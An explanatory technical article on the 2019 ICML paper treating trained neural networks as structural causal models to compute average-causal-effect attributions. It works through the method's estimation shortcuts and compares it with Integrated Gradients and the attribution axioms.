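# "Neural Network Attributions: A Causal Perspective" (ICML 2019): measuring the causal effect of a network's inputs on its outputs

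## How a trained network is treated as a causal model

A neural network turns a list of input numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, into an output through so many intermediate calculations that nobody can simply read off which inputs mattered. Attribution methods try to identify them by giving an input feature a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributes to the output. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) proposed using causal inference to compute these scores. They treat the trained network as a causal model and ask how much the average output changes when someone sets one input to a chosen value from outside. The resulting score is the average causal effect (ACE) of that input value.

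The work began at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad. According to Chattopadhyay's CV, the project dates to 2018 and was part of a research assistantship under Vineeth N Balasubramanian, which also produced Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based technique for explaining image classifiers. A 2018 poster by Chattopadhyay and Balasubramanian, also titled *Neural Network Attributions*, already included the causal model, the ACE and its baseline. In it, they thanked Honeywell Aerospace for funding and help with aircraft data, and Anirban Sarkar for discussions. Sarkar and Piyushi Manupriya then joined as authors of the full paper, which the four presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2019. In the paper, they acknowledged Honeywell India and two arms of the Indian government, which paid through a scheme called Uchhatar Avishkar Yojana.

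### Attribution as a causal question

The 2019 paper uses the definition of attribution from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline input x′ used for comparison, an attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). For an image classifier, this gives one number per pixel, and colouring each pixel by its number produces a heat map, usually called a saliency map. The simplest candidate for aᵢ is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to xᵢ. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "cat" by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.2.

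Chattopadhyay and colleagues change one word of the definition. They call an attribution the *effect* of an input feature on the output, and write that asking for an effect is "an inherently causal question". The change is smaller than it looks, because Sundararajan and colleagues had already justified their baseline with counterfactuals: when people blame something, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the new definition as a standard for judging existing methods. They argue that gradients measure how much a small nudge would matter and miss the input's causal influence, and that methods that fit a simple regression to the network's behaviour pick up correlations.

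The charge against gradients is too strong if taken literally, because nudging an input and recording the output is an intervention. The paper itself classes gradients as a special case of an *individual* causal effect, which is the effect for one particular input vector with the other inputs held fixed. The paper adds an average over the values of those other inputs.

The method measures an input's effect on the network's prediction, which may differ from its effect on the outcome being predicted. When NDTV's *IIT Hyderabad Researchers Develop Method To Understand AI Models* (2019) covered the work, Balasubramanian illustrated it by asking which patient attribute was "causally responsible for the heart attack". The method alone can only identify the attribute responsible for the network's *prediction* of a heart attack. In a later talk, *Causality in Explainable AI*, Balasubramanian (2023)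 considers a network that predicts heart disease from high blood pressure when body-mass index may cause both. Such a network could respond strongly to blood pressure, and the effect on its prediction would be real, even if much of the link between blood pressure and disease in the patients was due to body mass.

### Structural causal models, interventions and d-separation

A structural causal model (SCM) has four parts: the variables it explains, external noise variables it leaves unexplained, a function that computes each explained variable from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. The noise is the only source of randomness, so once its values are known, the functions determine every explained variable.

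Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, give an example with loan applicants. Each variable is 1 (true) or 0 (false), and three of the equations are:

- high income = U₁
- high expenses = high income, flipped if U₃ = 1
- negative cashflow = (high expenses and not high income), flipped if U₂ = 1

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are noise. For an applicant with U₁ = 0, U₃ = 1 and U₂ = 0, the equations give low income, high expenses and negative cashflow.

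An intervention, written do(x = α), replaces the equation for x with the constant α. If we apply do(high expenses = 0) to this applicant and recalculate the third equation, the negative cashflow disappears. Income stays the same because expenses don't cause income. If we instead apply do(negative cashflow = 0), the expenses stay high. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it because, when the noise rarely flips anything, an applicant observed to have low expenses probably has a low income too, whereas forcing an applicant's expenses down tells us nothing about their income.

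The last piece of vocabulary is d-separation. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two variables are d-separated if no open path of influence runs between them, and in that case they are statistically independent. A shared cause leaves a path open: two quantities that both depend on income will tend to move together. A shared effect blocks it. In the loan model, negative cashflow without a guarantor leads to unsecured exposure, so cashflow and guarantor both have arrows into exposure, yet learning that an applicant has a guarantor tells us nothing about their cashflow. (If we already know the applicant's exposure, the path opens and it does tell us something.)

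### From network to causal model

Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that networks can be "trivially interpreted as SCMs". Their Proposition 1 covers feedforward networks, in which signals pass from each layer to the next without looping back. Every neuron becomes a variable, and its function is the one the network already uses to compute its value from the layer below. Input neurons have no layer below, so their values come from noise variables, which stand for whatever process in the world generated the data. Nobody has to discover the causal structure, because training has already fixed every function.

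A toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the idea:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Corollary 1.1 removes the hidden neurons by substitution. Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ into the formula for y makes y a function of x₁ and x₂ alone. If neither input is ever negative, that function is the larger of the two, y = max(x₁, x₂). In a deep network, we repeat the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. The diagram then has no hidden nodes, and its arrows run directly from inputs to outputs. For a realistic network, the resulting formula would be impractical to write out, but running the network evaluates it. However, the reduced model doesn't show how the hidden layers work.

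The input we intervene on is d-separated from all the other inputs (Proposition 2). The proof considers the possible paths from one input to another. Some pass through an output neuron, which blocks the path because it is a shared effect of the inputs. The rest pass through a shared noise variable and are open in the original data. Intervening on an input blocks these paths too, because it cuts every arrow into that input, including the one from the shared noise.

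By Corollary 2.1, setting one input leaves the distribution of every other input as it was in the data: P(xⱼ | do(xᵢ = α)) = P(xⱼ). The means and covariances of the other inputs can therefore be computed from the training set, and the paper's estimation procedure depends on this.

In the toy network, suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every data point because both record the same hidden quantity, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When x₁ happens to be 0 in the data, so is x₂, and the output is 0. Under do(x₁ = 0), the output equals x₂, which keeps its full spread, so the output averages ½. We want this behaviour when measuring what x₁ does on its own, but it requires evaluating the network at combinations that its training data never contained, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 0.8.

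### What the inputs may do to one another

The proof of Proposition 2 does not cover an arrow directly from one input to another. If x₁ caused x₂, cutting the arrows *into* x₁ would leave the arrow from x₁ to x₂ in place. The proposition therefore depends on the paper's explicit assumption that inputs may share a hidden common cause but do not cause one another.

*Neural Network Attributions* assumes that a network's inputs don't cause one another, though they may be correlated. For images, it supports this with a thought experiment: someone could paint one part of a picture an odd colour, and the neighbouring pixels need not change. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other because the same object and the same light produced them. This seems right for pixels. The paper's more general defence is weaker. It is that machine-learning models often make this assumption, using techniques such as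 principal component analysis to remove correlations between inputs where required. But the assumption already allows for correlation, and decorrelating a dataset doesn't show that no input caused another. *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models* (Balasubramanian, 2022) called the setting "often valid".

It can easily fail with tables of facts about people, as the loan example shows. Suppose a network computes a risk score of 0.1, plus 0.2 if expenses are high, plus 0.4 if cashflow is negative. Suppose also that half of all applicants have a high income and that U₂ never flips the cashflow equation. Under Corollary 2.1, raising expenses from low to high doesn't change the distribution of cashflow, so the average score rises by 0.2. Under the loan equations, however, high expenses would also make cashflow negative for the low-income half, adding another 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, so the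 average score would rise by 0.4.

Which figure is right depends on what we want to know. The 0.2 describes the effect of the expenses input inside the network, where the assumption holds by construction because no connection runs from one input neuron to another. The 0.4 describes what would happen to applicants' scores if their spending actually rose. Neither figure measures the effect on actual defaults, and the scores reflect that effect only as well as the network has captured default. The 2019 paper refers to assumptions about "the causal structure of the input data", so its claim is plainly about the world as well as the network's connections. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Balasubramanian's group, addresses the 0.2 difference between the two figures. The 2019 paper recognises one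 exception to the assumption, recurrent networks that feed each output back in as the next input, and treats them separately.

### The average causal effect and its baseline

For a variable x that is either 0 or 1, the standard definition of the average causal effect on y is

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)],

the average of y when we force x to 1, minus the average when we force it to 0. The inputs of a network usually vary continuously, and then no pair of values is the obvious one to compare. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore score each value α of an input xᵢ separately, against a common reference:

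ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline(xᵢ).

The first term is the interventional expectation, the average output when xᵢ is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the average of this expectation over α drawn uniformly between the lowest and highest values of xᵢ.

In the toy network, suppose x₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and x₁ is set to α. With probability α, x₂ falls below α and the output is α. Otherwise the output is x₂, which then averages (1 + α)/2. The interventional expectation is therefore (1 + α²)/2. Its average over α from 0 to 1 is ⅔, so the ACE of x₁ = α is α²/2 − ⅙.

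Ideally, according to the paper, the baseline would lie on the network's decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral. A simpler reference, such as the output when the input is zero, would make the scores depend on how the data were encoded. As evidence, the paper cites *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), in which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on pixels coded from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with pixels coded from −1 to 0, changing only the biases of the first layer so that both networks gave identical outputs. With a baseline of all zeros, Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, produced different saliency maps for the two networks, because zero means black under one coding and white under the other.

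The same thing happens to x₁ if we subtract 1 from all its values and adjust the toy network to compensate:

| Original value of x₁ | Average output under do | ACE, average baseline | Score against "zero", original coding | Score against "zero", shifted coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.13 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

The ACE column is the same under both codings because the range shifts with the data. This holds even if every pixel shifts by a different amount, since each input has its own range. Kindermans and colleagues found that a black-image baseline worked under the uniform shift but failed when they added a checkered pattern to the images.

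"Neural Network Attributions: A Causal Perspective" uses the uniform distribution by default because, without further information, the person intervening is equally likely to pick any value in the range. An analyst with more information can use another distribution or a meaningful reference value instead. The default depends on where the range ends, although the paper calls it "unbiased and adaptive". If a single stray record had x₁ = 2, the range would double, the baseline would rise from 0.67 to 1.08, and the score for x₁ = 1 would fall from 0.33 to −0.08, even though the network had not changed.

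A positive ACE means that setting the input to a given value raises the average output above its mean over the input's range, and a negative ACE means that it lowers the average output below that mean. The scores average to zero over that range by construction, so an input with positive scores at some values must have negative scores at others. In the toy network, the ACE of x₁ is zero near 0.58 only because the curve crosses its own average there. If the ACE is zero at *every* value, the interventional expectation is flat, and "Neural Network Attributions: A Causal Perspective" concludes that the input has no causal effect on the output. That is correct for the average effect, but individual effects can cancel. For example, if y = x₁ × x₂, with x₂ equal to 1 or −1 equally often, the average output is zero wherever we set x₁, even though changing x₁ changes the output in every case.

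## How the average causal effect is computed

To compute an ACE, we need the interventional expectation at each value α. We can estimate it directly by setting the chosen input to α in every row of the training set, running the network on each altered row and averaging the outputs. For example, suppose the network is y = max(x₁, x₂) and the training set has four rows, in which x₂ is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. With x₁ set to 0.5, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.6. With x₁ set to 0, the average is 0.45. Repeating this for many values of α gives a curve, and subtracting the curve's average height from it gives the ACE at each value.

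Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this procedure, but in most of their experiments they replace it with an approximation that needs only the means and covariances of the inputs.

### The link to partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman had already proposed this curve in 2001 as the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the data. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe the usual way to estimate it, which is to fix the feature and average the model's predictions over the training rows. The direct estimate uses the same steps, so the ACE is a partial dependence curve minus its own average.

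Subtracting the baseline also has a counterpart in Britton (2019), where *VINE* uses centred partial dependence curves, which show the change from the average prediction. The ACE differs only in weighting every value in the input's range equally when it takes the average. This can move the whole curve up or down but doesn't change its shape. Friedman's partial dependence plots already gave a global view like the ACE's, although people don't usually class them as attribution methods. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't cite Friedman, and they write that such a view is "not possible with any other attribution method".

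Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for such a curve is identical to Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, which recovers a real-world causal effect from observational data. For the curve to show that effect, the model must predict well, the chosen feature must not cause any of the other features, and those other features must account for every common cause of the chosen feature and the outcome. They applied this to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston, where they had to assume that pollution caused none of the other predictors, such as the crime rate or the distance to the city centre. Prices seemed insensitive to nitric oxides until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they dropped. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal.

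When the features do cause one another, the curve has a narrower causal meaning. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) shows that it gives the natural direct effect on the model's output, which is the effect of changing one feature while the others keep the values they already had. In the paper's simulation, parental income raises school funding, funding raises graduates' salaries, and income has a negative direct effect on salaries. A random forest trained on this data predicted higher salaries as parental income rose with funding held fixed, so its curve described the forest correctly but showed the wrong direction for income's direct effect in the simulated world.

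The ACE also has the known faults of partial dependence. In Britton's example, a model of health records has to make predictions for children as tall as the tallest adult in the data, and these outlandish predictions can skew the average.

### Noise and cost

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding the direct estimate. They first argue that the "curse of dimensionality" would give it a high variance. But for an average over n independent rows, the variance is

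Var(f) / n,

where Var(f) is the variance of the network's output across rows once we have set the chosen input to α. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, derive this result for partial dependence, and the number of inputs doesn't appear in it. If the output is a probability, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so 10,000 rows give a standard error of at most 0.005 whether the network has four inputs or 784. The curse of dimensionality would matter if we tried to cover every combination of input values, since ten values for each of 20 inputs already make 10²⁰ combinations. Averaging over rows avoids that.

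Subtracting the baseline can reduce the noise further. Heiß and colleagues show that the sampling variance of a centred curve comes entirely from interactions between the chosen feature and the others. If the network adds up a separate function of each input, sampling error shifts the whole curve by the same amount, and the subtraction removes the shift. Reusing the training data can in theory bias the estimate, but they found the bias negligible in their simulations.

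The other, much stronger reason is the amount of computation. Every value of α requires running the network on the whole training set. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so scoring every pixel at 100 values would take 4.7 billion runs of the network. We could use a random sample of the images and use the variance formula to calculate how much accuracy we lose. Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged over random samples in one experiment, on a network that generates images of digits from 20 inputs.

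### The Taylor approximation

Their usual method replaces the network with a quadratic function that matches it near the average input. The average of a quadratic is easy to calculate. Let μ be the list of input means, with α in place of the mean of xᵢ. The second-order Taylor expansion around μ is

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ).

Here ∇f(μ) contains the slopes of the output at μ, and the Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes with each input.

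Now average both sides over the data, keeping xᵢ at α. The term f(μ) is a constant and stays as it is. The first-order term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. In the last term, the average of (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ) is the covariance of xⱼ and xₖ. Writing C for the table of covariances, we get

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(HC),

where Tr(HC) means: multiply each entry of H by the matching entry of C and add up the results. We calculate the other inputs' means and covariances from the training set once and reuse them for every α. The entries of C that involve xᵢ become zero, since a constant doesn't vary.

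Suppose f = x₁ · x₂², where x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ has mean 1 and variance 0.25. Under do(x₁ = α):

- f(μ) = α · 1² = α
- the second derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, so the correction is ½ · 2α · 0.25 = 0.25α
- the interventional expectation is 1.25α

This is exact, because the function is quadratic in x₂ and the true average of x₂² is 1² + 0.25 = 1.25. The baseline is the average of 1.25α for α between 0 and 1, or 0.625. At x₁ = 0.8, the ACE is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Running the function at the mean of x₂ without the correction would give an ACE of 0.3.

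The approximation can also fail completely. Let f = x₁ · max(0, x₂), where x₂ is normally distributed with mean −0.5 and variance 1. At the mean of x₂, the function's value and its first and second derivatives with respect to x₂ are all zero. The formula therefore gives an interventional expectation of 0 for every α, and we would conclude that x₁ has no effect. But x₂ is positive about 31% of the time, and the true expectation is about 0.198α. The formula misses this because it uses only the function's value and derivatives at the mean.

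The toy network contains two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x) and are among the most common building blocks of neural networks. If x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, the true interventional expectation under do(x₁ = α) is (1 + α²)/2, but the Taylor formula gives the larger of α and ½. Raising x₁ from 0 to 0.4 increases the true expectation from 0.50 to 0.58, while the formula's result stays at 0.50.

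Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that they assume smooth activation functions, but the network in their Iris flower experiment uses ReLU. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, except for any curvature that a smooth final layer adds. Without such a layer, the formula amounts to running the network on an average flower with one measurement changed. The Iris dataset has only 150 flowers and four measurements, so the direct estimate would have taken little compute.

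### Causal regressors

Calculating a new expectation for every input value would be slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculate it at evenly spaced values across the input's range and fit a polynomial in α, which they call a causal regressor, to the results. Scoring a new value then only requires evaluating the polynomial and subtracting the baseline. (One sentence in the paper reverses the subtraction, which would flip the sign of every score.) To make a saliency map for an image, the method evaluates each pixel's polynomial at that pixel's value.

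"Neural Network Attributions: A Causal Perspective" uses Bayesian model selection to choose the order of the polynomial. For each order, the method calculates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the calculated points averaged over all the coefficients that the prior allows, and it keeps the order with the highest. A high-order polynomial can take many more shapes, so it gives each of them less probability and is chosen only if the extra bends improve the fit enough to make up for this. The baseline is the integral of the polynomial over the input's range, divided by the length of the range. A polynomial suits a smooth curve like (1 + α²)/2, but it can only approximate a curve with a sharp corner. The paper mentions splines, which join several polynomials end to end, as an alternative.

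The Bayesian fit also gives a predictive variance at each α, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest calculating more points where it is high. This helps with gaps between the points, but the variance can't reveal errors in the points themselves. In the ReLU example above, the Taylor formula returns zero at every α. A flat line fits those zeros perfectly, so the predictive variance would be tiny even though the curve is wrong.

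### Networks with many inputs

For a network with 784 inputs, the Hessian has more than 600,000 entries, and computing it takes roughly one backward pass per input. But the formula needs only the single number Tr(HC), which Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a way to compute without forming the Hessian.

They begin with an eigendecomposition of the covariance table. This finds a set of perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of one another, in the sense of having zero covariance, together with the variance along each. Call the directions eᵣ and the variances λᵣ, and let vᵣ = √λᵣ · eᵣ. Then C is the sum of the tables vᵣvᵣᵀ, and

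Tr(HC) = Σᵣ vᵣᵀ H vᵣ.

Each term is the curvature of the network along one direction, scaled by the variance in that direction. We can measure it by taking a small step ε forwards and backwards from μ:

vᵣᵀ H vᵣ ≈ [f(μ + εvᵣ) + f(μ − εvᵣ) − 2f(μ)] / ε².

In the example f = x₁ · x₂², the only remaining direction is x₂, with standard deviation 0.5. The two outputs are α(1 + 0.5ε)² and α(1 − 0.5ε)², so the expression equals 0.5α. Half of that is 0.25α, the same correction as before.

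The paper sets ε to 10⁻⁶. Dividing by ε² multiplies any rounding error by 10¹², so in standard 32-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about seven digits, the error would be larger than the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error is usually tolerable.

On an MNIST network with four hidden layers, the shortcut took 0.04 seconds per calculation, compared with 3.04 seconds using the exact Hessian. At 100 values for each of 784 pixels, one output would take 52 minutes with the shortcut and 66 hours with the exact Hessian. The two versions of the second-order term agreed almost perfectly. This is good evidence for the shortcut, but it doesn't measure the error of the formula itself, since both versions evaluate the same formula.

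Two of the "three forward passes" that Chattopadhyay and colleagues count for the shortcut are batches with one input per direction, so with 784 directions the network evaluates about 1,570 inputs for each α. With the same number of evaluations, we could instead average the outputs over 1,570 randomly chosen training images. This would avoid the Taylor error, and if the output is a probability, the standard error would be at most 0.013.

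### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in its hidden neurons. Its diagram contains loops, which can leave a causal model without a unique solution. Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the loops by unfolding the network in time, so that each input at each time step becomes a separate variable. If the network never uses its outputs as later inputs, they can treat the unfolded network like a feedforward one.

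Their aircraft network does reuse its outputs. It predicts the next set of sensor readings and takes the prediction as its next input, so changing a reading now changes the inputs that follow. The training data no longer give the right means and covariances. For each value α, the procedure is therefore:

1. Take every training sequence up to the time of the intervention, since the past can't change.
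2. Set the chosen reading to α.
3. Run the network forward, feeding each prediction back in, to generate the later inputs.
4. Calculate the means and covariances of the resulting sequences and put them into the Taylor formula.

Unlike the feedforward method, this procedure includes indirect effects that pass through later inputs. But these later inputs are the network's predictions of the flight, and a real aircraft might respond differently. The procedure also loses the main computational advantage of the Taylor formula, because it runs the network on every training sequence for every α. We could get the interventional expectation by simply averaging the final outputs of the simulated sequences.

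To limit the computation, Chattopadhyay and colleagues look back only τ time steps. For each sequence, they compute the Jacobian, the table of slopes of all the outputs at time t with respect to all the inputs k steps earlier, and find the largest k at which its determinant is not zero. τ is the average of these values over the sequences. They argue that a one-to-one relationship between an earlier input and the output would require a nonzero determinant, so they drop the steps where the determinant is zero. Calculating τ takes one backward pass per sequence. For the aircraft network, τ was about 20 seconds, and the released code computes it in a separate step.

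The test is a poor measure of influence. If two outputs both equal a + b, they depend on a and b, yet the determinant is 1 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 0. The determinant exists only if each step has as many inputs as outputs. A negligible influence can also pass the test. If an input's influence halves at every step, its slope after 100 steps is about 10⁻³⁰, which still isn't zero. In practice, the cut-off may then depend on rounding or on a chosen threshold.

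### Later speed-ups

Reddy and colleagues found the calculation too slow on flight-simulator data and made two changes. In one, which they call binning, they do most of the computation in advance by calculating and storing the interventional means and covariances for the training sequences. When a new sequence arrives, they find the most similar stored sequence and the nearest stored value of α, and reuse the statistics stored for that pair. To save memory, they group similar training sequences into clusters and store statistics only for the cluster centres.

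The other change replaces the Hessian with JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian, so that only first derivatives are necessary. They timed every combination on recurrent networks that detect anomalies in three datasets, with between 48 and 96 features each. The times are in minutes:

| Second-order term | Binning | Parking brake | Wrong flap setting | Multiple brake anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | No | 64.5 | 69.3 | 176 |
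| Exact Hessian | Yes | 21.5 | 25.5 | 73 |
| 2019 shortcut | No | 20 | 41 | 91 |
| 2019 shortcut | Yes | 0.13 | 20 | 25 |
| JᵀJ | No | 18.5 | 24 | 48.5 |
| JᵀJ | Yes | 0.004 | 1 | 3 |

The 2019 shortcut was only about two to three times faster than the exact Hessian here, compared with 76 times on MNIST. A likely reason is that computing the means and covariances takes much of the time for recurrent networks, and the shortcut doesn't speed up that step. Binning does speed it up, and it cut the time for all three versions of the second-order term on all three datasets. The fastest time, 0.004 minutes (about a quarter of a second), presumably leaves out the offline stage.

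The JᵀJ replacement is hard to justify. It comes from the Gauss–Newton method, where it approximates the Hessian of a squared error, but the Taylor formula requires the Hessian of the network's output. For f = x₁ · x₂² at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 1, the slope with respect to x₂ is 1.6, so JᵀJ is 2.56 and the correction is 0.32 instead of 0.2. For a straight line, the correct second derivative is zero, but JᵀJ is the square of the slope. JᵀJ is also never negative, so it can only raise the estimated average, even where the network's output curves downwards.

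## How the method compares with gradient attributions

Gradient methods explain one prediction at a time, so the score for one feature depends on the values of all the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this dependence a bias. The average causal effect (ACE) removes it by averaging over the data, but this can hide effects that differ from case to case.

### Individual effects and Integrated Gradients

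Suppose a network has learned to multiply its two inputs, so that y = ab, and consider the input a = 3, b = 5. The output is 15. If we set a to 4 and leave b alone, the output becomes 20, so the *individual causal effect* is 5. For an input vector u in general, the effect is

f(u with xᵢ set to α) − f(u).

Dividing the effect of a very small step by the step's size gives the gradient, which is also 5 here. Methods that cover part of an image and record the change in the output also measure individual effects, but with larger steps.

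In an appendix, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same function at x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1000 to argue that gradients mislead. The gradient is 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, yet they hold that x₂ contributes more to the output of 5000. Whether it does depends on what we compare the output with. Adding 1 to x₁ raises the output by 1000 and adding 1 to x₂ raises it by only 5, but setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

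Integrated Gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the comparison explicit. We choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move from it to the actual input x in a straight line, changing all the features at once. The score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line).

Sundararajan and colleagues found that averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line was usually accurate enough. In the product example, moving from [2, 2] to [3, 5] changes a by 1 and b by 3. The gradient for a is b, which averages 3.5 along the line, so a scores 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. The gradient for b is a, which averages 2.5, so b scores 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The scores add up to 11, which is the rise in the output from 4 to 15.

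IG also has a causal meaning. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that each gradient on the line between IG's two inputs is the limit of an individual causal effect, so IG is a weighted average of such effects. Reddy and colleagues nevertheless classify the ACE as causal and IG as non-causal, though they agree that both capture only direct effects. The practical difference is that IG averages over points on that line, while the ACE averages over the dataset.

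### Does a matter more when b is large?

The main example in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' paper applies integrated gradients (IG) to y = ab at two inputs, [3, 5] and [3, 100], both with baseline [2, 2]. Computing the average causal effect (ACE) for comparison requires a range for each input, so let a be uniform between 0 and 10 and b uniform between 0 and 100. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 3 × 50 = 150, and the average over all values of a is 250, so the ACE of a = 3 is −100.

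| Input [a, b] | IG of a | IG of b | ACE of a | ACE of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5] | 3.5 | 7.5 | −100 | −225 |
| [3, 100] | 51 | 245 | −100 | 250 |

The integrated gradients (IG) score of a rises from 3.5 to 51 even though a is 3 in both inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading, because the whole difference between the two outputs comes from b. The average causal effect (ACE) of a stays at −100, as they want.

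When the output is the product of a and b, a matters more when b is large. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output if b is 5, and 100 if b is 100. Integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of [2, 2] explains why each output differs from 4, the output at the baseline. To explain why the output rose from 15 at [3, 5] to 300 at [3, 100], we should use [3, 5] as the baseline. IG then gives 0 to a and 285 to b, which is the answer Chattopadhyay and colleagues say is correct.

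The ACE doesn't describe either input very well. Setting a to 3 instead of its average of 5 lowers the output by 10 when b is 5 and by 200 when b is 100. The ACE of −100 is the average of this effect over all values of b. That average may be useful to someone who wants to know how a network treats a feature in general, but a loan applicant asking about their own rejection needs the effect for their own input.

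In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a formal reason to settle the question before choosing a method. They proved that IG, and other methods that share two of its mathematical properties, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem doesn't cover the ACE because it lacks one of those properties, that the scores add up to the change in the output. They recommend defining the task concretely, after which running the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method.

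### The five axioms

Researchers also compare attribution methods by axioms, which are properties that a good method ought to have. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use five, and the last two columns give their verdicts:

| Axiom | Requirement | IG | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservativeness | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity | If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. | Yes | Yes |
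| Implementation invariance | Two networks that always give the same output get the same scores. | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, they get equal scores whenever their values and baselines are equal. | Yes | Yes |
| Input invariance | Adding a constant to the data and adjusting the network to compensate leaves the scores unchanged. | No | Yes |

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. IG gives the correct total of 1 because it includes the gradients between x = 0 and x = 1, where the function rises. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, avoid the problem by using larger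 differences in place of gradients. However, their scores can differ between networks that compute the same function with different layers, which violates implementation invariance.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider conservativeness irrelevant because the ACE measures causal strength and needn't divide up an output. If a network only adds up separate functions of its inputs, the ACEs sum to the output minus its average over the input ranges. This no longer holds when inputs interact, as in the product example. At [3, 100], the ACEs sum to 150, but the output is only 50 above its average of 250.

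The claim about symmetry is wrong as stated. Multiplication is symmetric in a and b, and both have an ACE baseline of 250. But at a = b = 5, the ACE of a is 0 and the ACE of b is −225, because b has a wider range. The symmetry axiom holds only if the two features also play the same role in the data.

Input invariance is the only axiom on which Chattopadhyay and colleagues rank the ACE above IG. They infer from other methods' failure under constant shifts that the values of other inputs bias the scores. But a method can satisfy this axiom and still give scores that depend on other inputs. Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradients satisfy it, yet the gradient of ab with respect to a is b, the value of the other input. IG also satisfies it if its baseline moves with the data, as the average training image would.

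### Sensitivity and the cost of averaging

Suppose a network outputs the product ab, where a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Every average causal effect (ACE) is zero, because the effect of setting one input cancels out when averaged over the other. Integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of [0, 0] attributes 0.5 to each input at [1, 1].

This is a counterexample to the sensitivity claim. The inputs [1, 1] and [0, 1] differ only in a, and their outputs are 1 and 0, so the axiom requires a nonzero score for a, but the ACE is zero. The reference baseline, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues say secures sensitivity, doesn't do so here, because even if we replace their average baseline with the value a = 0, we subtract zero from zero. The claim can hold for a function of one variable, since there are no other inputs to average over, but with several inputs the ACE is sensitive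 only to changes in the average output.

The average causal effect (ACE) and integrated gradients (IG) both give a score of zero to any input that has no effect on the network's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this requirement the dummy axiom. A nonzero score from either method therefore shows that the network uses the input.

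Effects can cancel in trained models too. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2014), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points in which the outcome rose with a feature X₂ at a slope of 5 when another feature was positive and fell at the same slope when that feature was negative. A boosted-tree model fitted to these data had a nearly flat partial dependence curve for X₂. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for building age was also largely flat, although predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

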